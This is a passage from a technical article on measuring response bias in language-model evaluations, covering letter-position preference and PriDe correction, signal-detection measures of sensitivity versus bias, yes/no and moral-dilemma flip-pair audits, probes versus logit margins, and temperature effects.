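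In the first experiment, they shuffled the letters, so that the options might be labeled B, D, A, C from top to bottom. Because each letter could now appear at any position, any remaining imbalance between letters had to come from the letters themselves. For gpt-3.5-turbo, the RStd barely moved, from 5.5 to 5.1. In the second experiment, they removed the letters and had the model choose the text of an option, so only position could cause an imbalance. The RStd fell to 1.0, which indicates that nearly all of this model's preference was token bias.

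Removing the letters lowered RStd by an average of 6.4 points across the 20 models, but Llama-30B only fell from 8.5 to 7.0, and llama-2-13B rose from 7.5 to 9.6, perhaps because its token and position biases had partly canceled. Removing the letters also changed how the models answered. gpt-3.5-turbo had to write out its chosen option, and the open models were scored on the likelihood of each option's text. Part of the change in RStd may come from this different way of answering, which also lowered accuracy by 2.1 points on average. Because of that loss, Zheng and colleagues advise against removing the letters as a fix for the bias.

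Two other simple remedies did little to reduce gpt-3.5-turbo's letter preference. Telling the model that the options were in random order and that it should treat them without bias raised the RStd to 6.1, and asking it to think step by step lowered the RStd to 4.5.

### How PriDe works

The most thorough remedy is option permutation, which means asking each question several times with the options in different orders. With four options, four rotations put every option under every letter once. The evaluator averages the probability of each option's content over the rotations and takes the option with the highest average as the model's answer. This requires four times as many model runs. PriDe ("debiasing with prior estimation"), proposed by Zheng and colleagues, permutes the options for only a small sample of questions and uses the letter preference estimated from that sample to correct the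 rest.

PriDe rests on an assumption about how the probabilities arise. For a given question, the probability of a letter is taken to be proportional to the product of a prior for that letter and a belief about the option it labels:

P(letter i) ∝ prior(letter i) × belief(content under letter i)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Over the four rotations each letter labels each option once, so the belief terms add up to the same total for every letter, and what differs between letters is the prior. The procedure follows from this:

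1. Draw a random sample of the test questions, for example 5%, and run each in all four rotations.
2. For each sampled question, average the log-probability of each letter over the rotations, and apply softmax so that the four values sum to one. This is the question's estimated prior.
3. Average these priors over the sample.
4. Run every other question once, in its original order, divide each letter's probability by the average prior, and take the largest.

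Suppose that on a two-option question the model gives "A" a probability of 0.8 in one order and 0.6 after the options trade places. It answers "A" both times, so it chooses different content each time. The geometric means are √(0.8 × 0.6) = 0.69 for A and √(0.2 × 0.4) = 0.28 for B, which rescale to a prior of 0.71 and 0.29. Dividing each order's probabilities by the prior and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives A 0.62 in the first order and B 0.62 in the second, so the corrected answer has the same content and the same probability in both orders.

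The procedure needs no answer key. With a 5% sample, it takes 1.15 times as much compute as an ordinary run, because the model answers 5% of the questions four times and the rest once. An estimate from one subject area worked reasonably well in another, though Zheng and colleagues recommend making a new one when the questions change a lot. An evaluator who compares a model before and after steering should estimate the prior each time, because steering may have changed it.

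With a 5% sample, PriDe lowered the average RStd on MMLU from about 12 points to about 5 and raised average accuracy by 1.2 points. It mostly changed answers the model had given with low confidence, usually to the model's second choice. PriDe can also raise the RStd of a model with little preference, as it did for llama-2-70B, from 4.1 to 5.7.

Full rotation raised accuracy by 4.9 points. PriDe's gain grew with the share of questions sampled, to 2.6 points at 40% and 4.1 at 80%, mainly because the sampled questions receive full rotation. Rotating 80% of the questions would account for about 3.9 points (80% of 4.9). A model of how a letter preference affects accuracy helps explain why rotation gains so much more than division by a prior.

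### A choice model for any number of options

The hit and false-alarm rates used earlier describe two options. For m options, let b_k be the preference for letter k and let s be the advantage that an option gains from being correct. Then

P(answer k | key j) ∝ exp(b_k + s·1[k = j])

where 1[k = j] equals 1 if k is the correct letter and 0 otherwise. Dividing by the sum over all m letters turns these values into probabilities. Only differences between the b's matter, so one of them can be set to zero. The probabilities stand for shares of answers over many questions. The answer to any one question may be fixed, but questions differ in how strongly they point to each option, and the formula describes the result of that variation.

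Take four options and s = 1.5, so that exp(s) = 4.48. Without a letter preference, accuracy is 4.48/(4.48 + 3) = 59.9% wherever the correct answer is. Now set b_A = 1 and leave the other preferences at zero:

| | No preference | b_A = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers A when the key is A | 59.9% | 80.2% |
| Answers B when the key is A | 13.4% | 6.6% |
| Answers B when the key is B | 59.9% | 48.7% |
| Answers A when the key is B | 13.4% | 29.5% |
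| Accuracy on a balanced key | 59.9% | 56.6% |

C and D behave like B, so the balanced score is (80.2 + 3 × 48.7)/4 = 56.6%. An intervention that only removed this preference would raise the score by 3.3 points.

Sensitivity can be recovered from four of these shares. When the key is A, the ratio of "A" answers to "B" answers is exp(s + b_A − b_B). When the key is B, the ratio of "B" answers to "A" answers is exp(s + b_B − b_A). Multiplying the two cancels the preferences and leaves exp(2s), so

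s = ½ ln[P(A|A)·P(B|B) / (P(A|B)·P(B|A))]

Without a preference, this is ½ ln[(0.599 × 0.599)/(0.134 × 0.134)] = ½ ln 20.1 = 1.5. With b_A = 1, it is ½ ln[(0.802 × 0.487)/(0.295 × 0.066)], which is again 1.5. A similar expression gives the preference, ½ ln[P(A|A)·P(A|B) / (P(B|B)·P(B|A))] = b_A − b_B, which is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. Steering that adds a constant to one letter's logit would change this preference estimate but not the first expression.

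With two options, s is half the log of the odds ratio of hits to false alarms. *The conditional approach to evaluating detection performance* derives that log odds ratio as the measure of sensitivity in Luce's choice model, a version of signal detection theory that uses logistic curves instead of normal ones. Normal curves can also handle four options and a preference for each, but the researcher has to fit an integral numerically. *Auditory Sketches*, a study of how well people recognize simplified sounds, uses this method because the usual conversion from percent correct to d′ assumes that no response has an advantage.

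We can test the logistic version on MMLU. We define w_k as exp(b_k) divided by the sum of all four such terms. The odds of a correct answer at letter k are exp(s)·w_k/(1 − w_k), and the four moved scores determine s and all the w's. For llama-30B, s = 1.28 and the strongest letter preference is for A, with w_A = 0.37. The logistic version predicts that llama-30B will choose A, B, C and D on 35%, 25%, 22% and 17% of balanced questions. The observed shares were 35%, 27%, 22% and 16%.

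It also predicts the accuracy that each model would have without its letter preference, which can be set beside what PriDe and full rotation achieved:

| Model | Original accuracy | Predicted without preference | PriDe, 5% sample | Full rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama-30B | 53.1% | 54.6% | 54.0% | 57.2% |
| falcon-inst-40B | 51.5% | 52.4% | 51.8% | 53.7% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 67.2% | 67.7% | 68.0% | 69.8% |

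PriDe comes within 0.6 points of the prediction each time, while full rotation exceeds it each time. The excess can't come from removing a fixed preference. Rotation combines four readings of every question, and errors that differ between the readings partly cancel. Zheng and colleagues offer a similar explanation, comparing the rotations to a mixture of experts. Part of the gain from averaging over permutations therefore comes from the greater sensitivity of the whole procedure. An evaluator who averages the steered runs but not the unsteered ones would credit steering with an improvement that came from the averaging.

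### When an item is either known or not

The choice model gives every question the same s, but a student taking an exam knows some answers and guesses others. *A Signal Detection Model for Multiple-Choice Exams* (2021), by the psychologist Lawrence DeCarlo, accounts for this with a mixture of two choice models, one for items the examinee knows and one for the rest. In both, the examinee picks the option that seems most plausible, but the correct option has an advantage only on the known items.

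In the extreme case, the model gets every item it knows right and guesses on the rest according to its letter preferences. If it knows 46.5% of the items and has no preference, it scores 46.5% plus a quarter of the remaining 53.5%, which is 59.9%, the same as before. With b_A = 1, it guesses "A" 47.5% of the time and each other letter 17.5% of the time. On a balanced key, a quarter of its guesses are still right, so accuracy stays at 59.9%.

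The formula for s now incorrectly gives different values for the same set of known items: 1.5 without the preference, 1.41 with b_A = 1 and 1.87 with b_A = 3. An evaluator who relied on it would report a loss of sensitivity at b_A = 1 and a gain at b_A = 3. Under this model, the difference P(A|A) − P(A|B) equals the share of known items, 46.5%, in all three cases.

Experiments on language models fit neither extreme perfectly, but they rule out the one in which a model either knows the answer or guesses. If the preference acted only on guesses, removing it could not change accuracy on a balanced key. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) ran every question in all rotations, which balances the key exactly. Dividing out PriDe's prior raised accuracy by about 0.5 points on average. Dividing by the same prior with its letters scrambled, a control comparable to steering with a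 random vector, lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. A letter preference evidently overrides partial knowledge on some questions.

The simple model also fails when sensitivity differs between letters. *A mathematical model for distinguishing bias from sensitivity effects* (Sridharan, Steinmetz and colleagues, 2013) describes the problem for people or animals that watch two locations. A subject who sees well at location 1 and not at all at location 2 can answer "2" whenever nothing appears at location 1, so the answers look sensitive to both locations. The remedy is to include trials with no stimulus and let the subject decline to answer, which a standard multiple-choice test does not allow. With four letters, an evaluator can at least compute s for each of the six pairs. If the six values differ by more than chance would explain, a single s does not describe the model.

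### What remains after correction

PriDe also assumes that a model's letter preference is the same, or nearly the same, on every question. Ok and colleagues tested how far that holds with 41 open-weight models and 12 benchmarks, including MMLU. They separate two quantities that a measure like RStd combines. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the model's chosen content changes as the options rotate. The positional skew is how unevenly the answers to those questions are distributed over the letters. Across all rotations, the standard deviation of how often the model picks each letter is exactly the flip rate times the skew, because a question whose answer stays on one option adds one answer to every letter.

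One of their examples is a question about which type of energy a radiator gives off. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, answered "A" in all four rotations, so it was right only when "heat" was option A. In the other three rotations, "heat" had probabilities of 0.44, 0.44 and 0.32, while option A had 0.56, 0.56 and 0.68. Correcting for a prior that favors A over the letter assigned to "heat" by 1.3 to 1 would fix the first two answers. The third would need a ratio of more than 2.1 to 1, so a single average prior can fix some rotations of a question and miss others.

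This happened on a large scale. On benchmarks with at least three options, moving all the correct answers from a model's worst letter to its best raised accuracy by 16.7 points on average. PriDe cut this difference to 9.6 points. But the flip rate hardly changed, because 3.5% of questions stopped flipping and 2.7% started. In 15.4% of model pairs, the rotation determined which model scored higher, both before and after the correction. Ok and colleagues note that *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs* (2025) had already found that PriDe lowered RStd on average but raised other measures of bias.

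Flips were most common where a model's two leading options had nearly equal probabilities. A second reading helps in these cases. One method is to present each question with its options in a given order and then in reverse, and multiply each option's two probabilities. This removed about a third of the flips, narrowed the range to 8.2 points and raised accuracy by 2.8 points. It also raised by 6.2 points the share of questions on which the model chose the same wrong answer in every rotation, so the added consistency was often in wrong answers. Applying PriDe first and then the reversal narrowed the range to 5.3 points, the lowest of any combination with PriDe.

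Developers can also train a model to give the same answer whatever order the options are in. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) does this with a reward for consistency. Such training is also an intervention, so any accuracy it adds needs the same analysis as a gain from steering.

Larger and newer models have less letter preference to correct, though not always. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment of moving every MMLU answer to one letter. The gap between the best and the worst letter, in points and without any correction, was:

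| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer, five examples | Step by step | Step by step, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Reasoning before answering helped most of these models far more than it had helped gpt-3.5-turbo, and DeepSeek-V3.2 showed almost no gap in its extended thinking mode. But even with step-by-step prompts, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese and Qwen3-32B had one of 29.5 points in Arabic. Those tests used only 1,425 questions per language, so noise could explain a gap of a point or two, but not gaps this large. Steering experiments usually read a single token from an open-weight model, as in the first two columns, where the gaps are widest.

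The newest closed models can answer an identical prompt differently, so Ok and colleagues also repeated prompts unchanged to avoid attributing random changes to option order. On 535 MMLU questions, gpt-6.1-sol changed its answer 1.6% of the time when the options were reordered and 1.7% of the time when the prompt stayed the same. For gpt-5.6-terra, the figures were 6.7% and 6.2%. Only gpt-6-luna changed its answer reliably more often after reordering, at 21.0% against 16.8%. None of the three showed a detectable preference for any letter.

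Drops in score need the same checks as rises, because they can also result from a shift toward particular answer positions. *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) traced one model's drop to answers concentrating on two middle options, regardless of where the correct answer was.

Permuting the options separates a model's preference for a letter from its preference for an option's content, but it treats all of the content preference as the model's belief about the answer. Better estimation can't fix this. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) shows that models also prefer options that name well-known things. On questions designed to exploit this preference, warnings and step-by-step prompts gained at most 4 points, while a correction that explicitly modeled popularity gained 21 to 34. PriDe is not built to remove this preference, because a name is equally well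 known under any letter.

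## Yes/no questions: a model that always says yes, and what a yes consists of

Response bias can make a model give the same answer to every question in a yes/no test, whereas a model biased toward one letter on MMLU still uses the other three. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open-weight model, whether a conclusion followed from a list of premises. It answered YES to all 1,200 items, and half of the conclusions were invalid, so its accuracy was 50%.

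The items came from 30 patterns of logical argument, each written in 20 subject areas. Each of the 600 arguments appeared once with its true conclusion and once with a foil, a false conclusion that differed from the true one by a single change. In most foils, that change added or removed a negation. The model also answered YES to 503 further foils generated by fixed rules.

Because the hit rate and the false-alarm rate are both 1, sensitivity can't be measured from the answers, but it can be measured from the logit margins, here logit("YES") − logit("NO"). The margins had an AUC of 0.887, which corresponds to a d′ of 1.71, higher than that of the model that scored 70% in the worked example.

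The model answered YES every time because all 1,200 margins were above zero. Their mean was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, using the standard deviation of valid conclusions and foils together. The criterion c uses the narrower spread within each kind of item, and on that scale the model's c is about −6.

### A one-parameter correction

If the margins are in a useful order but all too high, subtracting the same number from each should correct the answers. Villuri and colleagues chose this number, the new threshold, using 29 of the 30 argument patterns and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for every pattern. The threshold was about 2.93 each time, and accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Under the equal-width model, the best possible accuracy with a d′ of 1.71 on a balanced key is Φ(0.86), or 80.5%, so moving the threshold recovered essentially all the accuracy the margins allowed.

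The correction doesn't need the answers to the other 29 patterns. Setting the threshold at the median margin, so that half of the answers become YES, also gave 81%. This requires knowing only that half of the conclusions are valid. If that share were unknown, the median could be a poor threshold.

Contextual calibration, which estimates the bias from an input without content, reached only 55.9% accuracy. Its estimates varied by two standard deviations depending on the placeholder text. A threshold fitted under one phrasing of the question transferred imperfectly to others. Accuracy was 77–83% where the two phrasings had similar offsets, but 63–75% where they differed by about two standard deviations.

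Villuri and colleagues applied the correction to the recorded margins without steering the model. But a steering vector that lowered every margin by 2.93 would raise accuracy by the same 31 points. Someone reporting that experiment could easily describe the increase as a large gain in logical reasoning, although d′ would not have changed.

Larger and newer models can have this problem too. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found strong biases toward "yes" in some current models and toward "no" in others, including reasoning models. It scores each model by the lower of its accuracies on yes-items and no-items, because the average can hide the bias. Qwen3-0.6B would score 0 under this rule instead of 50%. The rule makes the bias obvious, but it also exaggerates the effect of removing it. With the threshold at the median, Qwen3-0.6B gets 81%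 of each type right, so its score would rise by 81 points with no gain in sensitivity.

### Four worked examples in the prompt

Few-shot prompting, which puts a few solved examples before a question, is a common way to improve a model's score. Villuri and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B four solved examples from two argument patterns and tested it on the 1,120 items from the other 28 patterns. They recorded each item's margin with and without the examples. The two d′ values and the best possible accuracies below follow from the AUCs under the equal-width model.

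| | No examples | Four examples |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50.0% | 81.9% |
| Margins above zero | 100% | 52.2% |
| Mean margin, in standard deviations | +4.64 | +0.01 |
| AUC of the margins | 0.880 | 0.893 |
| d′ | 1.66 | 1.76 |
| Best accuracy at any threshold | 80% | 81% |

Even without the examples, the margins separated valid conclusions from foils well enough for 80% accuracy with a well-placed threshold. The examples raised accuracy by 32 points, mostly by moving the center of the margins almost exactly onto the threshold. Better separation accounts for only about one of those points, though the accuracies alone would suggest that the examples had taught the model to do the task.

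Many items changed rank when the examples were added, with a rank correlation of 0.79 between the two sets of margins, but the changes for better and worse nearly canceled. The small rise in AUC is also uncertain. On the full set of 1,200 items, the 95% interval for the AUC without examples ran from 0.864 to 0.912. Pairing the items would make the interval for the change narrower than that range suggests.

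When the model could write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning before answering, its accuracy rose to 90.2%. No threshold on the original margins could produce that score, so the reasoning must have improved the evidence behind the answers. It may also have changed the bias.

### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

A model that performs at chance may still contain usable information that the margin doesn't reflect. To look for it, Villuri and colleagues trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to predict from a model's activations whether a conclusion is valid. They again tested it only on argument patterns that were not in the probe's training data. The probe's AUC was 0.964, compared with 0.887 for the margin.

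Comparing the two AUCs leads to one of three diagnoses for a model whose answers carry no information:

| Diagnosis | AUC of the margin | AUC of the probe | What could recover the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | A new threshold |
| Concealed | Near 0.5 | High | Access to the activations |
| Absent | Low | About equally low | Neither |

Qwen3-0.6B is mainly miscalibrated on the logic test, with a little concealment. The gap between probe and margin was 0.076 (95% interval 0.057 to 0.096). In the larger Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, it was 0.010 and 0.008. Villuri and colleagues conclude that much of what earlier research called hidden knowledge was available in the output logits.

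A model can separate valid conclusions from foils without following the logic, because a false conclusion may sound less plausible than a true one. A probe still reached 0.817 from the conclusion alone, and 0.933 on foils made by negation. On foils that used the same words but swapped who did what to whom, the probe reached only 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. The model therefore did use the premises, but part of its apparent sensitivity on the whole test came from plausibility.

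A maze task removed that shortcut. The prompt listed an ant's moves on a grid and proposed a final position, and each false position was the true endpoint of another path in the test. The proposed position alone therefore gave no clue, and a probe given only that position scored 0.500. Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin's AUC was 0.538 and the probe's was 0.581, which Villuri and colleagues classify as absent. On paths of two or three moves, the figures were 0.587 and 0.704. Some information was recoverable on the short paths, but a new threshold would raise accuracy only to about 56%.

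*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a much larger gap on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Scores computed from the models' outputs had AUCs of 0.44 to 0.64 for telling correct answers from incorrect ones, while probes reached 0.80 to 0.94. On ordinary question sets, the two methods performed about equally well. A model that has absorbed a misconception will confidently give the wrong answer, so its outputs reflect what it treats as true, even when that is false.

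However, a high probe score doesn't establish that the model knows the answer, because the probe learns from labeled examples and may pick up any feature that happens to correlate with correct answers. When Villuri and colleagues had models write conclusions themselves, ten features of the visible text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness for Qwen3-4B with an AUC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for the hidden-state probe. The small models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to spot from the text alone. To support a claim of concealed knowledge, a probe should therefore outperform both the margin and a control that uses only the text.

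### How far the threshold explains changes between prompts

Villuri and colleagues tested whether the diagnosis held beyond one model and one prompt, using five models, three phrasings of the question, four sets of answer labels and two orders of the options, for 120 combinations. In 90 of them, the labels were words with a relevant meaning. Across these, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero in either direction, with a rank correlation of −0.93. Beyond about two standard deviations from zero, accuracy was at chance no matter how well the margins separated the items.

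The AUC varied too little for changes in sensitivity to explain the differences in accuracy. Within each model, accuracy varied two to eight times as much as the AUC. Correcting the threshold for each prompt also removed most of the variation in accuracy. In Qwen3-4B, the standard deviation of accuracy across prompts fell from 10.7 points to 2.2.

The other 30 combinations used arbitrary symbols as labels. For example, the prompt might tell the model to answer "B" if the premises supported the conclusion and "A" if they did not. The correction could fail completely on these combinations. With one order of the options, Qwen3-4B's margins had an AUC of 0.03 (equivalent to a d′ of −2.66). The margins separated the two kinds of conclusion almost perfectly but in the wrong direction, so accuracy stayed near 50% after correction. The model had misapplied the answer encoding, which is the prompt's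 rule for what each letter means.

When Qwen3-8B wrote its answers freely, it scored 84.8%, well below the 93.2% of the smaller Qwen3-4B. But 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither YES nor NO, and the researchers counted these as errors. When they restricted the choice to those two words, Qwen3-8B scored 94.3% and Qwen3-4B scored 92.3%. The apparent loss of capability came from the format of the responses, and shifting the threshold could not have fixed it. An evaluator comparing two models or two prompts should report responses with no YES or NO separately from wrong answers.

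### Flip pairs

The offset of 4.6 standard deviations measures how strongly Qwen3-0.6B favored YES but doesn't explain why. Reordering the options made no difference, so a preference for the first-named option can't explain the bias. Negating the question swapped the correct answers, but the model still said YES nearly every time. At least two explanations remain. The model may favor the word "yes", or it may favor affirmative answers however they are worded.

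In surveys of people, acquiescence is the tendency to agree regardless of the question. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for it in language models and found that they favored "no", whether it meant disagreement or agreement. A preference for a word is therefore not the same as a tendency to agree or disagree. In English, replacing neutral A/B labels with yes and no increased the number of negative answers by 31% to 203%, depending on the model.

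*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separates several such preferences in ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models, using 20 moral dilemmas and 1.35 million model calls. The main analysis covers 18 dilemmas, because some models refused to answer the other two. Each dilemma is a choice between keeping to a rule and causing harm or breaking the rule for the greater good. Moral dilemmas have no answer key, so the experiment can't measure sensitivity. It instead measures each model's stance, which is how far the model favors the greater-good option, and separates this from the effect of how the question is asked.

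The basic tool is the flip pair, two versions of a question that differ in one respect. For example, one asks "Do you approve?" of the greater-good course and the other "Do you oppose?" Let p₊ be the probability that the model endorses the course when "yes" endorses it, and p₋ the probability when "no" does. Then

z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

b = p₊ − p₋

Here z measures the stance and b measures the pull toward "yes". Both run from −1 to +1. (This z is unrelated to the function z(x) used to compute d′.) Three imaginary models show how they work:

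| | "Yes" to "approve?" | "Yes" to "oppose?" | p₊ | p₋ | z | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 60% | 40% | 0.6 | 0.6 | +0.2 | 0 |
| Drawn to "yes" | 80% | 60% | 0.8 | 0.4 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| Always "no" | 0% | 0% | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The consistent model and the one drawn to "yes" have the same stance, but asking only "approve?" would make the second look much more favorable. Since p₋ is 1 minus the share of "yes" answers to "oppose?", z equals the difference between the two "yes" rates. This resembles the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, except that z doesn't require labeling either answer as correct.

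With no answer key, Huang needed another way to check that the flip pairs measure a real stance. The models also rated the acceptability of each course of action on numerical scales, and most described in their own words what they would do. A separate model then classified these free-text answers. The stance in them agreed well with both the ratings and the flip pairs, with a median correlation of 0.87 for each.

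The value of b also depends on how close a model is to being undecided. Huang models the two probabilities as

p₊ = σ((θ + m)/s) and p₋ = σ((θ − m)/s)

where σ is the logistic function, θ is the stance from the ratings, m is the strength of the pull and s is how gradually the answers change as the stance changes. Take m = 0.2 and s = 0.25. On a dilemma where θ = 0, p₊ is 0.69 and p₋ is 0.31, so b is 0.38. Where θ = 0.8, both probabilities are above 0.9 and b is only 0.07, though m is the same. An intervention that merely makes a model more decided can therefore reduce b without weakening the pull. Gemini 3 Flash had an apparent bias close to zero, but only 3 of the 18 dilemmas were close calls for it, so the test gave a bias little chance to appear.

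### Splitting a "yes" into its parts

In an ordinary yes/no question, "yes" is a word, a position in the list of options and an affirmative verdict. Huang first separated position from the other two by asking both questions of each pair twice, once with "yes" listed before "no" and once with the order reversed. Half the difference between the two values of b is the position effect, and their average is the word effect.

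Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest apparent bias of any model. With "yes" printed first, its b was −0.91, so it said "no" to nearly everything, whether asked if it approved or if it opposed. With "no" printed first, b was −0.48. The word effect is the average, −0.70, and the position effect is half the difference, −0.21, which is a pull toward the option printed last.

The word effect still combines a preference for the word "yes" with a preference for the affirmative verdict. To separate them, Huang replaced the words with labels such as A and B and told the model which one stood for yes. Each dilemma appeared in eight versions, covering every combination of wording ("approve" or "oppose"), label for yes (A or B) and option order. Across these versions, the affirmative verdict has each label, position and moral meaning equally often. If a model still gives it more than half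 of the time, the model is biased toward the affirmative verdict itself. Huang calls this verdict attachment and measures it as twice the share of affirmative answers, minus one.

The results for Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.6-Luna, both without reasoning, were nearly opposite:

| | Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna |
|---|---|---|
| **Yes/no answers** | | |
| Apparent bias, "yes" printed first | −0.91 | −0.08 |
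| Word effect | −0.70 | −0.03 |
| Position effect | −0.21 | −0.05 |
| **A/B answers** | | |
| Verdict attachment | +0.04 | +0.42 |
| Preference for the letter A | −0.40 | −0.12 |
| Position effect | −0.08 | −0.07 |

Neutrality doesn't explain Sonnet 4.5's tendency to say "no" to both questions, although a model that neither approved nor opposed could sensibly answer that way. When letters replaced the words, its strong tendency to choose the negative answer disappeared, and a tendency to choose the letter B appeared. In their free-text answers, models almost always committed to one course. The exact figures for Sonnet 4.5 are less reliable than those for the other models because many of its answers did not follow the required format. Only 43% of its planned yes/no comparisons were complete, and its A/B results rest on 11 dilemmas.

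### An audit that passes a biased model

An audit using yes/no questions in both wordings and both orders would flag Sonnet 4.5 but not Luna. However, when Luna answered with letters, it gave the affirmative verdict about 71% of the time, whereas a consistent model would give it 50% of the time. Luna's bias toward the affirmative verdict also appeared with four other pairs of labels and at all three reasoning settings, ranging from +0.16 to +0.42. Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4-mini showed a weaker form of the same pattern.

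The yes/no audit may have missed this attachment because two opposing pulls canceled. If the +0.42 is also present in ordinary yes/no questions, a pull of about 0.45 away from the word "yes" would bring the total to the observed −0.03. Alternatively, the attachment may arise only when the model has to express its verdict through a label. Luna favored "I do" by 0.29 when the labels were "I do" and "I do not", which makes a general aversion to affirmative words less likely. In either case, the audit result applies only to yes/no answers, and an evaluator who relied on it when switching to lettered answers would introduce a large bias.

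Huang's follow-up shows that the wording of the question matters as much as the labels. The original pairs changed only the verb, from "approve" to "oppose". In the follow-up, Huang rewrote the whole question so that one version asked about one course of action and the other about its opposite. Luna's verdict attachment with A and B fell from +0.42 to +0.13, with a 95% interval of −0.03 to +0.28. Its word effect in yes/no questions changed from −0.03 to −0.29, and its apparent bias grew to −0.35. The audit passed Luna with one pair of wordings but would have flagged it with the other. Sonnet 4.5's apparent bias hardly changed, from −0.91 to −0.96. A measured bias may therefore be specific to a combination of model and wording, and counterbalancing one pair of wordings does not show how the model will respond to another.

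### What requested reasoning changed

Huang also compared models at different reasoning settings. With a budget of 8,000 reasoning tokens, Sonnet 4.5's apparent bias shrank from −0.91 to −0.22. Luna's apparent bias barely changed (−0.08 without reasoning, −0.07 at low effort and −0.09 at high effort), but its verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.32 and then to +0.22. Someone who tracked only the apparent bias would have missed this change.

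Reasoning also changed Luna's stance. In the A/B questions, its average stance was −0.28 without reasoning, in favor of keeping to the rule, and +0.08 at high effort. Its numerical ratings moved in the same direction by 0.19 (95% interval 0.11 to 0.27). Both the response bias and the stance changed, so subtracting a fixed bias from Luna's original answers would not reproduce its answers after reasoning.

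Models don't always reason when reasoning is enabled. At low effort, Luna used no reasoning tokens in 60.5% of calls, and Sonnet 5 used none in 99.1%. For Sonnet 5, "no reasoning" and "low effort" are therefore nearly the same condition, so evaluators should report how many reasoning tokens a model actually used.

Hosted models can change between runs even if the evaluator changes nothing. Huang compared answers from Sonnet 4.6 in June and August 2026, with reasoning off and the same model identifier. One measure of the order effect shrank from −0.176 to −0.091, while the approve/oppose contrast stayed at −0.273. The comparison used only 11 matched groups of questions, so the size of the drop is uncertain. At its highest reasoning setting, Sonnet 4.6 had a position effect of −0.02, compared with −0.13 without reasoning, and its word effect was almost unchanged. Huang collected the answers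 with reasoning about two weeks after those without, so some of the improvement in position may be drift. Running both conditions over the same days, in mixed order, would have ruled that out.

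## Temperature, stated base rates and post-training: does sensitivity stay fixed when bias moves?

Separating sensitivity from bias is useful only if a model's readiness to answer "yes" can change without changing its measured d′. Otherwise, a change in d′ would be poor evidence of a change in capability. Psychologists test this on people by changing something that should affect only the criterion, such as the reward for each kind of answer or the stated share of signal items, and checking whether d′ stays the same. Researchers have run similar tests on language models, with mixed results.

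### Temperature

Temperature, T, is a sampling setting that divides every logit before the softmax. At a low temperature the model almost always picks its top-scoring token, and at a high one its choices are more random. Temperature doesn't affect a lettered test scored from the logits. Dividing every margin by the same positive number keeps the margins' signs and order, so the answers, d′, c and the AUC stay the same.

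Temperature matters when the evaluator samples the answer. On a two-option question with margin m and temperature T, the model then answers "A" with probability 1/(1 + e^(−m/T)). This is equivalent to adding random noise to the margin before comparing it with zero, with more noise at higher T. Take the model from the first worked example, with d′ = 1.28 and c = +0.64, and suppose its margins have a standard deviation of 1 within each kind of item. Sampling at T = 1 lowers d′ to about 0.66, c to 0.33 and accuracy from 70% to 62%, although the AUC of the margins is still 0.82. Similarly, *A Bayesian hierarchical model of trial-to-trial fluctuations in decision criterion* shows that in human data, sensitivity is underestimated when the criterion varies between trials.

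Cacioli, in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested whether temperature acts like a change of payoff when models write their own answers. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0. A model's correct answers were the signal items and its wrong answers were the noise items. The evidence was the model's confidence, measured as the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. Sensitivity here is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and c is how readily an answer counts as confident. Cacioli predicted in advance that temperature would move c and leave the AUC unchanged to within 0.016.

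Raising the temperature changed both bias (c) and sensitivity (AUC). When T rose from 0.1 to 2.0, Llama-3-8B-Base's c on trivia questions went from −2.51 to −1.43, and its AUC rose from 0.751 to 0.857. Across the six combinations of model and question set, AUC rose by 0.071 to 0.146. Accuracy fell every time, including from 59.2% to 33.6% for Llama-3-8B-Base, so the models had not become more knowledgeable.

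The comparison with payoffs fails because temperature changes the item being judged, while payoffs do not. A person who becomes more cautious still looks at the same picture, but a model at a higher temperature writes a different answer, and the evaluator measures confidence in that new answer. Many of the extra errors at high temperatures probably contain unlikely tokens, whose low log-probabilities make these errors easy to separate from correct answers.

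Cacioli also gave the models 2,000 trivia questions with four fixed options to see whether this test and the confidence scores gave similar estimates of sensitivity. Two models scored 97.5% and 94.5%, too close to perfect for a useful comparison.

A follow-up makes the temperature result less certain. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026), Cacioli reports that the automatic scorer had marked many correct answers wrong, including 53% of one model's and 26% of another's, particularly when a model wrote long answers. The follow-up corrected the labels, added a fourth model and measured the share of uncertainty about an answer's correctness that the confidence score removes. As the temperature rose from 0.3 to 1.0, this share barely changed in three of the four models and clearly increased only in Llama-3-8B-Base.

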